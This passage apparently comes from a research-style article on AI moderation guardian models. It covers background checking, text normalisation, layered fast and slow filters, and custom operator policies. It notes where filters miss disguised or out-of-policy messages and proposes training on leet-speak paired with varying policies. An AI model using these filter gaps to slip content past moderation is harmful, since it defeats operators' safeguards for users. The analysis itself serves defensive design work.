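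OpenAI sometimes lets a message through immediately while its reasoning model checks it in the background, and intervenes if the check finds it unsafe. Users don't have to wait, but a harmful answer may reach them before the check finishes. This seems a better fit for forum posts, which a moderator can still remove, than for instructions from a chatbot.

### What happens when the operator changes the criterion

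Normalisation and the characters-per-token filter work on the spelling, so they do not depend on the criterion. If the operator of a gaming forum replaces a rule about fraud with one about cheating, both still work unchanged. The exceptions are criteria about how a message is written, such as a disguise criterion or a rule that every line must start with a capital letter. The guardian model has to apply those to the original text, because normalisation may remove the feature that the rule is about.

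With answer checking, the operator can also change the criterion, provided that the guardian model reads a policy. Anthropic's classifiers, by contrast, need new training for a new rule, because their developers trained them on examples generated from the original rules.

In a layered system, if the operator rewrites the slow model's policy but the fast filter still screens for the old harms, messages that break only the new policy may never reach the slow model. For example, a fast filter trained on fraud and violence would probably not flag "Here is how to get unlimited coins without paying", even if the slow model's policy forbids talk of cheating.

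For each new risk, the fast mode of SingGuard-NSFA needs not only a new sentence stating the criterion but also a new small classifier, which requires labelled examples. The rest of the model stays the same, and going from five classifiers to 50,000 would add only 9 milliseconds. Another option is to give the slow model's criterion to a fast model that takes policies as input, such as PolicyLM.

Robustness gained in training is the hardest kind to apply to a new criterion. HaloGuard's developers fixed its policy before generating any data. Operators can adjust the threshold for each category but can't add new categories, so HaloGuard's training on disguised text is of little use to a forum that wants to catch talk of cheating.

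A model that accepts custom criteria could benefit more. Training on disguised examples can teach it to read leet-speak, which should help under any criterion. The same training can also teach it to connect particular disguised requests with harm, which may not help with a rule about cheating or competitors' products. A probe by He and colleagues gives some support for the first effect, since it detected harmful requests in ciphers once the main model had learned to read them. But the probe's target was the same kind of harm before and after the model learned the ciphers, so the experiment doesn't show what happens under a new rule.

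None of the evaluations described here trains a policy-reading model on disguised text and then tests it on disguised text under an unfamiliar policy. Developers could prepare a model for this by combining two methods they already use separately. They would show it the same message in plain spelling and in leet-speak, and pair each version with one policy that forbids the message and one that allows it. The correct verdict would then depend on the policy and the content, not the spelling.
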